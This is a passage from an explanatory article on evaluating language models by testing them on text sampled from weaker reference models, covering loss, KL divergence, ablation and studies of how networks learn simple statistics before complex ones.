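# Testing strong language models on text written by weaker ones to find what they have newly learned

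## What does it mean to test a strong model on a weaker model's text?

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. One way to look for what a strong model has learned beyond a weaker one is to run the strong model on text the weaker one generated and on ordinary text, mostly written by people, and compare the results. The weaker model's text contains only the regularities that model has learned. If an ability helps the strong model predict ordinary text but not the weaker model's text, the weaker model may lack that ability.

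Testing a strong model on a weaker model's text is not a standard method and has no settled name. A handful of studies use this design, but their authors were investigating other questions: whether networks learn simple patterns before complex ones, how models of different sizes develop during training, and which parts of a small network do which job.

Testing a strong model on a weaker model's text appeals to evaluators because they don't have to decide in advance what to look for. Developers usually assess models with a fixed set of tests for skills such as coding, reasoning or factual recall. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* that such tests detect only what their designers built them to measure. An Alignment Forum post, *building and evaluating model diffing agents*, calls what these tests miss "unknown unknowns".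 According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), unexpected capabilities often come to light only after a system is in use, and current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Kempf and colleagues work on model diffing, the search for systematic differences between two models, and testing on a weaker model's text is another approach to the same problem.

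### Prediction, loss and sampling

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, gives the example of "This is preposterous!", which might be split into six tokens: "this", "is", "prepo", "ster", "ous" and the exclamation mark. At every position, the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, which usually contains 30,000 to 250,000 tokens. After "It is raining", a decent model might give "outside" a probability of one quarter and "banana" a probability of almost zero. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it assigns more probability to the tokens that actually come next.

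Loss measures how far the model's predictions fell short. A token that the model gave probability *p* has a loss of −log₂ *p* bits, so the loss is 2 bits at a probability of one quarter, 4 bits at one sixteenth, and 0 at certainty. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens. Without averaging, a long text would usually have a higher loss than a short one simply because it has more tokens. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with *War and Peace* and *The Little Prince*. Some researchers measure loss in nats instead (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Others report perplexity, which converts the loss into a number of equally likely choices, so a loss of 2 bits per token is a perplexity of 4.

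Sampling from a model means generating text with it. A program draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats. With the figures above, about one sample in four would continue as "It is raining outside". Any model that predicts text can therefore also generate it, and *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) treats language models as distributions over strings. The comparison depends on this because it uses a weak predictor to generate the text.

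The simplest predictor that can fill both roles is an n-gram model, which consists only of counts of short token sequences. A unigram model uses only the frequency of each token. A bigram model predicts each token from the one before it. If "York" follows "New" three times out of ten in its corpus, the model gives "York" a probability of 0.3 after every "New", regardless of the earlier tokens. Text sampled from a bigram model might read "in the end of the same time to be", which isn't good English as a whole, although each neighbouring pair of words is.

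A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in its training. Pythia, a family of public models from the research group EleutherAI, comes with many checkpoints, so anyone can compare the 12-billion-parameter model after 1,000 training steps with the same model at the end of training.

In-context learning is improvement in a model's predictions from what came earlier in the same text, with no change to its weights. If a story introduces an Inspector Wexford on the first page, the name becomes an easy guess after "Inspector" on the third. Researchers can detect this as loss that falls from the start of a text towards its end. (Chang and Bergen use the term more narrowly, for putting a few worked examples in a prompt.)

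Ablation means removing or neutralising a component of a network to see what depends on it. If switching off one component raises the loss at closing brackets from 1 bit to 3 but doesn't change it at other tokens, that component is probably involved in predicting closing brackets.

### The reference model and what it leaves out

The target model is the strong model under study, and the reference model is the weaker model it is compared with. Reference text is sampled from the reference model, and natural text is the kind of text the target model was trained on. "Weaker" means only that the reference model has a higher loss on natural text, so it can still contain things the target lacks. For example, a table of five-token counts over a huge corpus holds many stock phrases that a small neural network never memorised, even though the network predicts better overall.

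Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, used n-gram models as references. They counted tokens and token pairs in the Pile, Pythia's large training collection, sampled sequences from the resulting unigram and bigram models, and measured the loss of Pythia models on those sequences at successive checkpoints. They repeated this for sequences of three and four tokens, using a subset of the Pile. N-gram models are useful references because we know exactly what they lack. A bigram model predicts each token only from the one before it, so its text has no agreement between a verb and a distant subject, no topic and no plot. But these models capture so little that almost everything about language counts as new when they are the reference.

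Raising *n* has limited benefit because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially, leaving few examples of each. To avoid this problem, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, built networks whose depth limits how many tokens can interact in a prediction. One layer allows two tokens to interact, two layers allow three, and three layers allow five. They sampled text from these networks to make what they call clones of a data set. Because the interacting tokens need not be neighbours, a clone is richer than an n-gram sample, but its complexity still has a known limit.

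The reference can also be a smaller neural network. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) used Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and generated text with the smallest. A small network is a more demanding reference because it has already learned a good deal of grammar and some facts, so the target's remaining advantages are narrower and more interesting. But we can't tell from the network's design what it hasn't learned. Finding out takes a separate investigation, and the gaps may not follow a simple pattern.

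Very small networks are a partial exception. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, used a one-layer transformer as the reference for a two-layer one. Transformers are the standard architecture of language models, and their attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. A single head can link a token to one earlier token and so predict a third. More complicated patterns may need heads in different layers to work together, which is impossible in a one-layer model. Jesse Hoogland, one of the lead authors, described the one-layer model to Filan (2024), in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, as "a reference for what n-gram behavior is like".

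An evaluator would most want to use an earlier checkpoint of the target as the reference, since it shares the target's architecture and training data but lacks whatever later training added. How the two differ depends on how early the checkpoint is. Very early in training, a model's output mostly matches word frequencies and ignores context. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tracked what happens after that in more than 1,400 checkpoints from three architectures. The models' predictions came to resemble n-gram predictions of increasingly high order, up to the five-word sequences the study covered, and moved away from those of lower order. An early checkpoint is therefore similar to an n-gram model as a reference. A late one differs from the target in subtler ways that no one can specify beforehand,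 which would make it useful but also make its results hard to check.

The evidence for checkpoints is indirect, though. Michaelov and colleagues scored words in natural sentences and did not sample any text. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) did sample text, using checkpoints of a 124-million-parameter model to complete 100 passages. Later checkpoints produced longer and more coherent completions, but the researchers judged this by reading them. Belrose, Rende, Xia, Wang and their colleagues all used n-gram models or separate networks as their references.

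### Whole passages or single tokens

Reference text can come about in two ways, and they put the target model in different situations.

The more obvious arrangement is to have the reference model write whole passages. Belrose and colleagues sampled every token of their 2,049-token sequences from the n-gram model. Xia and colleagues gave their models the first five tokens of a real document and had them write the next 50. The target model then predicts tokens from context that the reference model wrote, and it can adapt to that text as it goes along, through in-context learning. The sampling method also matters. Drawing tokens at their full probabilities reproduces the reference model's distribution, while always taking the most likely token, or drawing only from the most likely few, gives more predictable text whose statistics differ slightly from the reference model's. Xia and colleagues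 used both of the latter methods, which suited their aim of seeing what kinds of text small models prefer.

The alternative leaves the context alone. The researcher takes natural passages, stops at each position, and asks what the reference model would put next. Wang and colleagues did this, as they put it, "for computational reasons". They did not even draw a token: at each position they compared the full list of probabilities from the one-layer model with the list from the target. The measure of the gap was the KL divergence, the extra loss from predicting text of one distribution with another distribution. For a context *c*, with *M* the reference and *f* the target, it is

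KL = Σₜ *M*(*t* | *c*) · log₂ [ *M*(*t* | *c*) / *f*(*t* | *c*) ],

where the sum runs over every token *t* in the vocabulary. The average of this quantity over all positions takes the place of the ordinary loss.

Suppose the context is "The All Blacks play rugby for New". A bigram reference uses only the word "New" and gives "York" 90 per cent and "Zealand" 10. The target also uses the mention of rugby and gives "York" 1 per cent and "Zealand" 99. The divergence is 0.9 × log₂ 90 + 0.1 × log₂ (0.1/0.99), or about 5.5 bits, which is large even though the target's prediction is better. This case would rarely arise in a whole passage generated by the same bigram model, because such a model almost never produces a coherent sentence about rugby that ends in "New". On whole passages, then, a new ability mostly goes unused or is wrongly triggered by accidental cues, while under the single-token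 arrangement it often applies and raises the target's divergence when it does. Two studies that both describe using a weaker model as the data distribution may therefore be measuring different things.

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), a paper on detecting machine-made text, uses a method closely related to the single-token arrangement. It introduces cross-perplexity, a measure of how surprising one model's next-token predictions are to another model over a given string.

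### Measuring behaviour and measuring internals

Given the two kinds of text, one can study the target's outputs or its internals. Chang and Bergen make the same distinction for the whole field. Behavioural studies treat a model as a black box that turns input text into probabilities, while mechanistic studies examine its internal representations, neurons and attention heads.

Belrose and colleagues measured behaviour through loss, and Xia and colleagues measured it through perplexity across model sizes and checkpoints. Behaviour is easy to measure but needs careful interpretation, because reference text and natural text differ in how predictable they are. Belrose and colleagues put the entropy of their unigram text at 2.89 bits per byte and that of their bigram text at 2.04. Entropy is the average loss of a perfect predictor, so no model can do better than that in the long run. A higher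 loss on reference text than on natural text therefore doesn't by itself show that an ability is missing or misfiring. The informative measures are how far the loss is above the entropy and how the loss changes with training or model size.

For each attention head, Wang and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient, which expresses how tightly the loss constrains the head's weights near their current values. Roughly, this means changing the weights slightly and measuring how much the loss rises. They did this with natural text and again with the one-layer model's predictions as the standard. A head with a high coefficient in the first case and a lower one in the second presumably does something the one-layer model cannot. Unlike a loss figure, this comparison shows where in the network the difference lies, but it doesn't show what the head does. Wang and colleagues still had to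 ablate heads and read examples to find that out.

### What counts as a new capability

In this setting, a new capability is any structure that the target model uses to predict natural text and the reference model does not. This is broader than the everyday meaning. Solving equations would count if the target solves them, the reference does not, and natural text contains equations whose next token depends on the solution. Closing a bracket that opened forty tokens earlier, or expecting "mind" after "keep that in", would also count if only the target does so. Most of the capabilities the comparison finds will probably be simple ones like these last two.

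What counts as a new capability also depends on the reference model. Even the most basic word order is new compared with a unigram model, while a model may have no new capabilities compared with yesterday's checkpoint. A benchmark score, by contrast, describes one model's performance on one task, and the skill being measured is named before the test begins. Comparing two models may show that the target uses something the reference lacks well before anyone can say what it is, if anyone ever can.

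Some abilities that an evaluator cares about may have little effect on the loss, because loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens are easy. Michaelov and colleagues found that word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context together explain up to 98 per cent of the variance in the probabilities that models assign to words. A skill that decides one token in a hundred thousand can matter a great deal in practice while barely changing the average. An ability that is never needed to predict natural text will not affect the loss at all. This is a particular concern with commercial systems, which are trained further on instructions and human preferences after they have learned to predict text. Belrose, Rende, Xia, Wang and their colleagues all worked with models that had no such further training and were much weaker than today's.

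## Why could a weaker model's text separate new abilities from old ones?

The comparison could work because the target model predicts natural text better than the reference model does, but no model predicts reference text better than the reference model, which drew every token from its own probabilities. Whatever else the target has learned about language can't help it predict reference text, and may well make its predictions worse.

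### Why nothing beats the reference on its own text

Let *p* be the distribution of natural text, *q* the reference model and *m* the target. A predictor's average loss is the entropy of the source, written H, plus the KL divergence from the source to the predictor. On natural text the losses are

reference: H(*p*) + KL(*p*‖*q*)

target: H(*p*) + KL(*p*‖*m*)

so the target's gain over the reference is KL(*p*‖*q*) − KL(*p*‖*m*). This is positive because the target is, by definition, the stronger model. On reference text the source is *q* itself, and the reference pays only the entropy:

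reference: H(*q*)

target: H(*q*) + KL(*q*‖*m*)

The target's extra loss is KL(*q*‖*m*), which is never negative. The proof takes one line. With sums over every text *x* that the reference can produce,

−KL(*q*‖*m*) = Σ *q*(*x*) log₂ [*m*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] ≤ log₂ Σ *q*(*x*) · [*m*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] = log₂ Σ *m*(*x*) ≤ log₂ 1 = 0.

The first inequality holds because the logarithm curve bends downwards, so an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The second holds because the target's probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The extra loss is zero only if the two models give the same probabilities to everything the reference can write. The argument also works at a single position, so it covers the case where the context is natural text and only the next token comes from the reference.

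This is a statement about averages, so a lucky sample could favour the target, but a large advantage is very unlikely. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, a text on choosing statistical models by how well they compress data, shows this for fair coin tosses. If someone fixes a code before seeing the tosses, the probability that it saves more than *k* bits is at most 2⁻ᵏ, so the chance of saving more than 20 bits is under one in a million. The same bound holds for any two distributions, and *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game* (2008) calls it the "no-hypercompression inequality". Twenty bits is very little over thousands of tokens, so if a target beats the reference on reference text by more than a trivial amount, the evaluator has probably made a mistake in the sampling.

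Jumelet and Zuidema came close to this limit in *Transparency at the Source* (2023). They derived a probabilistic grammar with about 2.5 million rules from 500,000 sentences of books, generated 7.5 million sentences with it, and trained small transformers only on those sentences. The grammar's own perplexity on its text was 183.1. The two networks that predicted from left to right reached 192.8 and 194.2, or about 0.07 and 0.08 bits per token above the grammar. When Jumelet and Zuidema trained one of the two architectures on the original book sentences instead, it reached a perplexity of 115.0 with far less training data. The grammar had evidently lost some of what makes real sentences predictable, and this kind of comparison is meant to detect such lost structure.

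The target's raw loss on reference text can be very misleading, because it can be low even when the target models the text poorly. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) showed this with some deliberately crude text generators. One of them repeatedly printed the 64 most common tokens of a news corpus, in order of frequency. A standard language model predicted this output better than real text from the corpus, with a perplexity of 29.4 against 56.9. The generator has no randomness, so its entropy is zero and the scoring model's entire loss, about 4.9 bits per token, is divergence.

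The entropy is easy to estimate when the reference is a language model. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2025) proved that a model's loss on a long text it generated approaches the average entropy of the next-token distributions it sampled from. An evaluator can therefore run both models on the same sample and subtract one loss from the other, provided both losses are measured over the same units of text.

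### A language of two-bit pairs

Suppose natural text consists of pairs of bits. The first bit of each pair is a fair coin toss, and the second copies the first 90 per cent of the time. The reference model has learned that 0 and 1 are equally common but treats all bits as independent. The target model has learned the copying rule exactly.

On natural text, both models have a loss of 1 bit on the first member of each pair. The reference also has a loss of 1 bit on the second. The target gives the copied value a probability of 0.9, so its loss on the second member is 0.152 bits when the copy happens and 3.322 bits when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits. The target's loss per pair is therefore 0.531 bits lower than the reference's.

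On reference text, the second bit matches the first only half the time. The target still predicts a copy, so its average loss on the second bit is 0.5 × 0.152 + 0.5 × 3.322 = 1.737 bits, compared with 1 bit for the reference. The rule that lowered the target's loss by 0.531 bits now raises it by 0.737 bits.

Now ablate the part of the target that does the copying, and suppose that the rest of the network falls back on even odds. The losses in bits per pair are then:

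| Target model | Natural text | Reference text |
|---|---|---|
| Copying component intact | 1.469 | 2.737 |
| Copying component removed | 2.000 | 2.000 |

The removal raises the target's loss by 0.531 bits on natural text and lowers it by 0.737 bits on reference text. This undoes both earlier differences, and the ablated target predicts exactly as the reference does.

How much a target loses on reference text is a poor guide to how useful an ability is, because the loss mostly reflects how confidently the target predicts a pattern that isn't there. A target that gave a copy a probability of 70 per cent would gain 0.363 bits on natural text and lose only 0.126 on reference text. One that gave a copy a probability of 99 per cent would gain slightly less on natural text, 0.323 bits, but lose 2.329 on reference text.

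### Removing a component and comparing the two texts

The same two-by-two comparison applies to a real network, with a component intact or removed and the text natural or reference. The relevant result is how removing the component changes the loss on each kind of text.

If the loss rises on natural text and falls on reference text, as with copying, the component probably uses structure that the reference text lacks and misfires when that structure is absent. This is the clearest sign of a new capability. A rise on natural text with no change on reference text also points to a new capability, but one that is inactive on reference text. A component that solves equations would behave this way if the reference never wrote anything resembling an equation. The inequality allows for this case because the target incurs extra loss only where its predictions differ from the reference's in contexts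 that the reference produces.

If loss rises on both texts, the component probably supports an old ability that the two models share, such as predicting words by how common they are. If loss rises only on reference text, the component may hold a simple pattern that something better has replaced on natural text, or it may help the target adapt to odd text while processing it. If neither loss changes, the component may do nothing, or another part of the network may be compensating for it.

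These readings depend on how the ablation is done. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that replacing a component's output deletes information the network needed, but can also feed in misleading information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement value that did the least harm. On a task in which the small language model GPT-2 had to complete a sentence with the right person's name, this constant did only 11 per cent as much harm as replacing the output with zero, and 33 per cent as much as replacing it with its average, for the median component. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero or average replacement therefore came from the choice of replacement.

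Spoofing could easily spoil the two-by-two comparison, because it might raise the loss on reference text and hide the fall in loss that marks a new capability. An evaluator can't use Li and Janson's measure unchanged, because it scores the ablated model by how closely it matches the intact one, so no removal can score better than leaving the model intact. The comparison needs the loss on the actual next tokens in both texts.

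### What the argument assumes

**The samples must follow the reference model's full distribution.** Most software doesn't generate text this way. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) describes the usual methods, which set the probabilities of some words to zero at each step. One popular method left "Trump" as the only possible continuation of a document that began with "Donald". A widely used Hugging Face library always picks the most likely token by default, according to its manual page, *Generation*. A user who turns on random sampling still draws only from the 50 most likely tokens unless another setting overrides this.

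Truncation breaks the inequality because the text then comes from a truncated version *q′* instead of *q*. The target's extra loss over the reference becomes KL(*q′*‖*m*) − KL(*q′*‖*q*), which can be negative. In the example with pairs of bits, suppose the reference always outputs its most likely bit and picks 0 when there is a tie. It then writes only zeros. It still assigns equal probability to 0 and 1, so its loss on its own output is 2 bits per pair. The target's loss is 1.152 bits, which is 0.848 bits lower, because the second bit of each pair always matches the first. Removing the copying component now raises the loss on both texts, so the comparison would classify copying as an old ability, although the reference has not learned it. Lowering the temperature, which exaggerates the differences between likely and unlikely tokens, can cause the same problem.

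Using the truncated model itself as the reference restores the inequality but makes the gain on natural text meaningless. That model gives zero probability to many tokens that people write, so its loss on natural text is infinite.

People truncate for a good reason, however. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, gave models of up to about 70 billion parameters the opening of an encyclopedia article, a story or a piece of code and had them continue it without truncation. The models' uncertainty per token grew as their own text got longer, whereas their loss on the human continuation stayed flat or fell slightly. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model occasionally draws a rare token and then has to continue from its own mistake. On prose, uncertainty grew about as fast in large models as in small ones. The inequality still holds for such text, but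 towards the end of a long passage the target's loss may reflect the reference's accumulated mistakes, which are little evidence about any particular ability. Using short passages limits the problem, and taking only a single token from the reference after a natural context avoids it.

**The reference must use the old structure well.** Otherwise, an old ability that the target has learned to rely on more can look new. Suppose the reference has learned to copy, but does so 60 per cent of the time instead of 90. On its text, the intact target has a loss of 1.420 bits on the second member of each pair. Without the copying component, the loss would be 1 bit. Removing the component thus raises the loss on natural text and lowers it on reference text, which is the pattern of a new capability, even though both models copy. The removal raises the loss on reference text only if the reference copies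 more than about 73 per cent of the time.

The reverse problem arises when the reference has learned something that the target hasn't, such as a stock phrase. The target then predicts reference text less well than the reference does. A high KL(*q*‖*m*) can't distinguish this from a new ability misfiring, but ablation may help, since removing a component of the target won't supply the missing knowledge.

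**Each component should have one function.** Suppose that, in a richer language, the copying component also had an older function worth 0.9 bits on either kind of text. Removing the component would raise the loss by 1.431 bits on natural text and by 0.163 on reference text. Because both changes are increases, the comparison would class the component as old. Subtracting one increase from the other gives 1.268 bits, the same as for copying alone, so the difference can reveal a new function that the signs of the changes don't show. This works only if the old function is worth the same on both texts, which we can't assume. Mixed functions are a realistic concern, because Wang and colleagues found attention heads that predicted simple token patterns early in training and had taken on other roles by the end.

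**One weak reference is rarely enough to show what a component does, because it lacks many things at once.** A component that helps on natural text and hurts on a unigram model's text could be doing almost anything. A series of increasingly strong references narrows the possibilities. If the component hurts on text from unigram and bigram models but helps on text from a trigram model, it probably depends on sequences of three tokens. The gains on natural text also add up along the series, so the evaluator can see how much of the target's lead over the weakest reference disappears at each step.

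N-gram models suit this purpose because their samples preserve the frequencies of sequences up to a chosen length and are otherwise as random as possible (maximum entropy). Belrose and colleagues call this "deleting" higher-order statistics. Moving from one n-gram model to the next therefore adds one known kind of structure, which is rarely true of moving between neural networks or checkpoints.

### A difference in prediction is not yet a skill

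Even if all these conditions hold, the comparison shows only that the target's probabilities differ from the reference's in a way that helps on natural text. The copying target might contain a general rule, "repeat the previous bit", or it might equally contain a memorised list in which 00 and 11 are common pairs and 01 and 10 are rare. Both would give the same probabilities for every pair, and so the same gain of 0.531 bits on natural text and the same deficit of 0.737 bits on the reference's text. The ablation results would also match if removing either one left the network giving 0 and 1 equal probability.

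Most people would call the rule a skill but hesitate to call the list one, because the rule would also work on longer strings or on symbols the model had never seen repeated. Neither natural text nor reference text contains such cases in this example. To tell the rule from the list, the evaluator would have to write new test material, and would first need to guess what the component does.

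## What does text from simple statistical models show about the order of learning?

Neural networks tend to learn the simple statistics of their training data before the complicated ones. Researchers call this the distributional simplicity bias. One of the main ways to look for it in a language model is to test the model, at many points in training, on text from an n-gram model or another simple reference. The idea came from work on photographs.

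### Photographs with the detail removed

A computer stores a photograph as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each colour at each pixel. The simplest statistics of a class of photographs, such as pictures of frogs, are the average of each number (a first-order moment) and the covariance of each pair of numbers (a second-order moment), which measures how much the two rise and fall together. Third-order moments involve three numbers at a time, and so on.

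Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, made three simplified clones of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They made the simplest clone from random images matching only the averages and covariances of each class, and used image generators of increasing quality for the other two. They trained the same network, from the same starting weights, on the real photographs and on each clone, and tested every version on real photographs.

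For about the first 50 training steps, the network trained on the crudest clone recognised real photographs as well as the network trained on real ones. The networks trained on the two better clones matched it for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. In its first 50 steps, which covered about 6,400 pictures, the network trained on real photographs apparently learned little beyond averages and covariances. Refinetti and colleagues saw the same pattern in several other architectures, and in a network that had already been trained on a much larger image collection.

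A model can learn simple statistics first without learning simple functions first. Refinetti and colleagues showed this with a single artificial neuron trained to separate two classes of points. Its dividing line stayed straight throughout training, so the function never became more complicated. But the direction of the line depended at first only on the average of each class, then also on the covariances, and finally on higher-order statistics.

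The experiment with photographs supports the first stage of this sequence better than the later ones. A Gaussian distribution can match the data's averages and covariances without adding any higher-order structure, but no distribution can match the data up to third order without adding higher-order structure of its own. The better clones are therefore more realistic by an unknown amount, and nobody can say which orders they contain. Two networks with equal accuracy may also classify different pictures correctly, and Refinetti and colleagues call for finer measures.

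Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov took the same approach to language in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026). They trained transformers on text sampled from a bigram model and from transformers with one, two and four layers. They were studying how loss falls as models and data sets grow, and found that the benefit of a larger model changed steadily with the complexity of the text, while the benefit of more data hardly changed. They did not examine what the networks learned first.

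### Grafting and deleting

Belrose and colleagues reversed Refinetti's experiment by training networks on real data and testing them on simplified data throughout training. This has the clear advantage of testing the network of interest directly, whereas Refinetti drew conclusions about it from other networks trained on clones.

Their reason for expecting a simplicity bias comes from expanding the loss as a series. For a single input number *x* with average μ, the average loss is

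E[*L*(*x*)] = *L*(μ) + (1/2) *L*″(μ) · E[(*x* − μ)²] + (1/6) *L*‴(μ) · E[(*x* − μ)³] + …

Each term multiplies one moment of the data by one derivative of the loss and divides by a factorial (2, 6, 24, 120 and so on). The high-order terms should therefore be tiny in an untrained network, as long as the derivatives are reasonably well behaved. Training can then make the terms grow, probably starting with the low orders. This argument motivates the prediction but doesn't prove it, since it relies on guesses about how the derivatives change.

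Belrose and colleagues proposed two criteria for saying that a network uses statistics up to some order *k* and no further:

- **Grafting.** If researchers change the first *k* moments of one class to match those of another, the network should treat the altered examples as members of the other class.
- **Deleting.** If researchers keep the first *k* moments and remove all higher-order information, the network should perform no worse.

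Grafting used optimal transport, a mathematical technique that alters each picture as little as possible while giving the class the required averages or covariances. A photograph of a dog altered to have the colour statistics of goldfish pictures still looks like a dog, but with reddish fur. Deleting used maximum-entropy samples, which are random apart from the chosen statistics.

Networks met both criteria fairly well early in training but later stopped meeting them. After 1,024 of 65,536 steps, one type of network assigned over 40 per cent of pictures with grafted averages and covariances to the class that supplied those statistics. Guessing would give 10 per cent, and a network that ignored the grafted statistics would score even lower because it would classify the pictures by their original objects. On the maximum-entropy pictures, accuracy peaked earlier when only the averages matched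 than when the covariances matched too. By the end of training, accuracy on simplified pictures had often dropped below 10 per cent.

The decline was much smaller on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Random pictures with the right averages and covariances still look like digits there, whereas those made from CIFAR-10 look nothing like frogs or aeroplanes. Performance on simplified data falls only if the simplification removes something the network has learned to rely on. The same should be true of text, so if a reference model captures most of what the target uses, testing the target on that model's text will show little of the target's progress.

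*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) reports a similar result with a different kind of graft. Any picture is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). In textures that look much the same everywhere, the amplitudes determine the pairwise correlations between pixels, and the phases carry all the higher-order structure, including edges. Ricci and colleagues trained a small network to tell cotton from lace and tested it on pictures whose phases they had swapped between the two fabrics. Early in training, the swap made little difference. Later, the network did noticeably worse on the swapped pictures, so it had started to use the phases.

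### How n-gram counts correspond to moments

Averages and covariances can be computed directly from brightness values, but not from words, because words aren't numbers. Belrose and colleagues extended these statistics, called moments, to text by proving that the moments of text are the frequencies of token combinations.

Suppose a language has two words, "apple" and "pear", represented as (1, 0) and (0, 1). The text "apple apple pear" becomes (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1). Each number is 1 if a particular word is in a particular place, and 0 otherwise. The product of two of these numbers is 1 only if both words are in their places, so its average over many texts, which is a second-order moment, is the probability of finding those two words in those two places. In the same way, a moment involving *k* different positions is the frequency of a combination of *k* tokens. A second theorem extends this to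 the vectors that language models use to represent tokens. If two sources of text have the same n-gram frequencies up to order *k*, the vectors have the same moments up to order *k*.

Text sampled from a bigram model is thus a rough counterpart of a picture with the right averages and covariances. The theorem also counts combinations with gaps in them, such as "the" followed two places later by "dog", but Belrose and colleagues left these out of their samples because storing them would have taken too much memory. Their bigram text is therefore not fully "second-order", because it keeps only the relationship between neighbouring tokens, whereas their simplified pictures keep the relationship between every pair of pixels.

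They also tested language models only by deleting statistics, without the second check, grafting, that they used on images. The language results therefore show just how well a model predicts text that has only simple structure.

### Pythia's loss falls, rises and falls again

The language experiment covered Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with 4,096 sampled sequences from each n-gram model.

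The loss on unigram and bigram text fell steeply at the start of training and reached a low point between steps 64 and 256. It then rose until about step 1,000, though by less than it had fallen, before falling again. Pythia models train for 143,000 steps, so the first fall and the rise both happened within the first 1 per cent of training.

The entropy of each kind of text is fixed, so any change in a model's loss on it is a change in the model's KL divergence from the n-gram model. As the loss first fell, the models' predictions on this text moved closer to those of the n-gram model. As the loss rose, they moved away again, even though the models were improving on natural text. We would expect this if the models had begun to use structure that n-gram text doesn't contain. The loss on unigram text reached its low point before the loss on bigram text did, which suggests that the models learned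 word frequencies before word pairs. The low point was also higher for unigram text, but this isn't evidence about learning, because unigram text has higher entropy.

The pattern faded as the reference models became stronger. The loss did not rise on three-token or four-token text, though on three-token text it levelled off at around the time it was rising on the simpler texts. Perhaps the three-token and four-token texts contain enough of what the language models were learning at that stage for the gains to make up for the mistakes.

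Belrose and colleagues checked whether the turning points were specific to one training run or caused by the training schedule, which changes most in the early steps. They compared runs from different random starting points, ten for each of three small Pythia models and five for the 410-million-parameter one, and found very similar curves. They also trained two small models with a much longer warm-up, the opening period in which the size of the weight updates gradually increases. The longer warm-up had no consistent effect on the overall shape of the curves.

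### Why did the loss fall a second time?

The second fall is harder to explain because the models were still learning structure that n-gram text lacks, which might have kept their loss on it rising, as happened with pictures. Belrose and colleagues suggest that the models had developed in-context learning, so that after a few hundred tokens of bigram text, a model could adjust its predictions to rely on only the previous token.

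If this is right, the loss should be lower late in a sequence than early in it. Belrose and colleagues plotted the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model at each position, for six checkpoints. In the early checkpoints, the loss was about the same at every position. In later ones, it rose over the first few tokens and then declined slowly. The initial rise is to be expected, because the text can mislead the model only once it starts to differ from real text. The first token of a unigram sample looks just like the first token of a real text, and so do the first two tokens of a bigram sample.

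This evidence is correlational, as Belrose and colleagues acknowledge, although they state more firmly in their conclusion that in-context learning drives the second fall in loss. The explanation also fits the timing on unigram text better than on bigram text. On unigram text, some in-context learning was visible by step 1,000, about when the loss began its second fall. On bigram text, it appeared only after step 8,000, well after the loss had started to fall. The exact moment is uncertain with only six checkpoints, but something else may have contributed to the early part of that fall. Removing the attention heads responsible for in-context learning would test the explanation directly. If it is correct, the second fall should disappear.

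Whatever its cause, the second fall means that a single measurement at the end of training could be badly misleading. A finished model may predict bigram text better than its checkpoint at step 1,000, even though it has learned far more of the structure that bigram text lacks. A later section covers whether a model's adaptation to strange text undermines the comparison more generally.

In the smaller models, the loss on n-gram text rose again late in training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that more sophisticated knowledge displaces the early n-gram knowledge in small models, while large models have room for both.

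### Clones of encyclopedia articles and children's stories

Rende and colleagues could test longer-range structure than n-gram counts allow, because the depth of their reference networks sets how many tokens can interact.

Their networks use factored attention, a simplified mechanism in which how much one token influences another depends only on their positions, whereas in an ordinary transformer it depends on what the tokens are. This simplification makes it possible to work out exactly what the network can express. A one-layer network scores each candidate for a missing word by adding a separate contribution from each context token, so each interaction involves two tokens, the context token and the missing word. The network squares its intermediate results between layers. Squaring a sum produces products of pairs, so in a two-layer network two context tokens can jointly affect the missing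 word, making an interaction of three tokens. With a third layer, those products are squared too, which brings in four context tokens. In general, *n* layers can capture interactions among up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 tokens, or 9 for four layers and 33 for six.

Rende and colleagues first checked this on artificial sequences in which exactly four tokens interact. A one-layer network did as well as the best possible model of two-token interactions, a two-layer network matched the best model of three-token interactions, and a three-layer network captured the full structure. The three-layer network learned in stages, and its loss plateaued at the level of the best two-token model and then at the level of the best three-token model before reaching its minimum.

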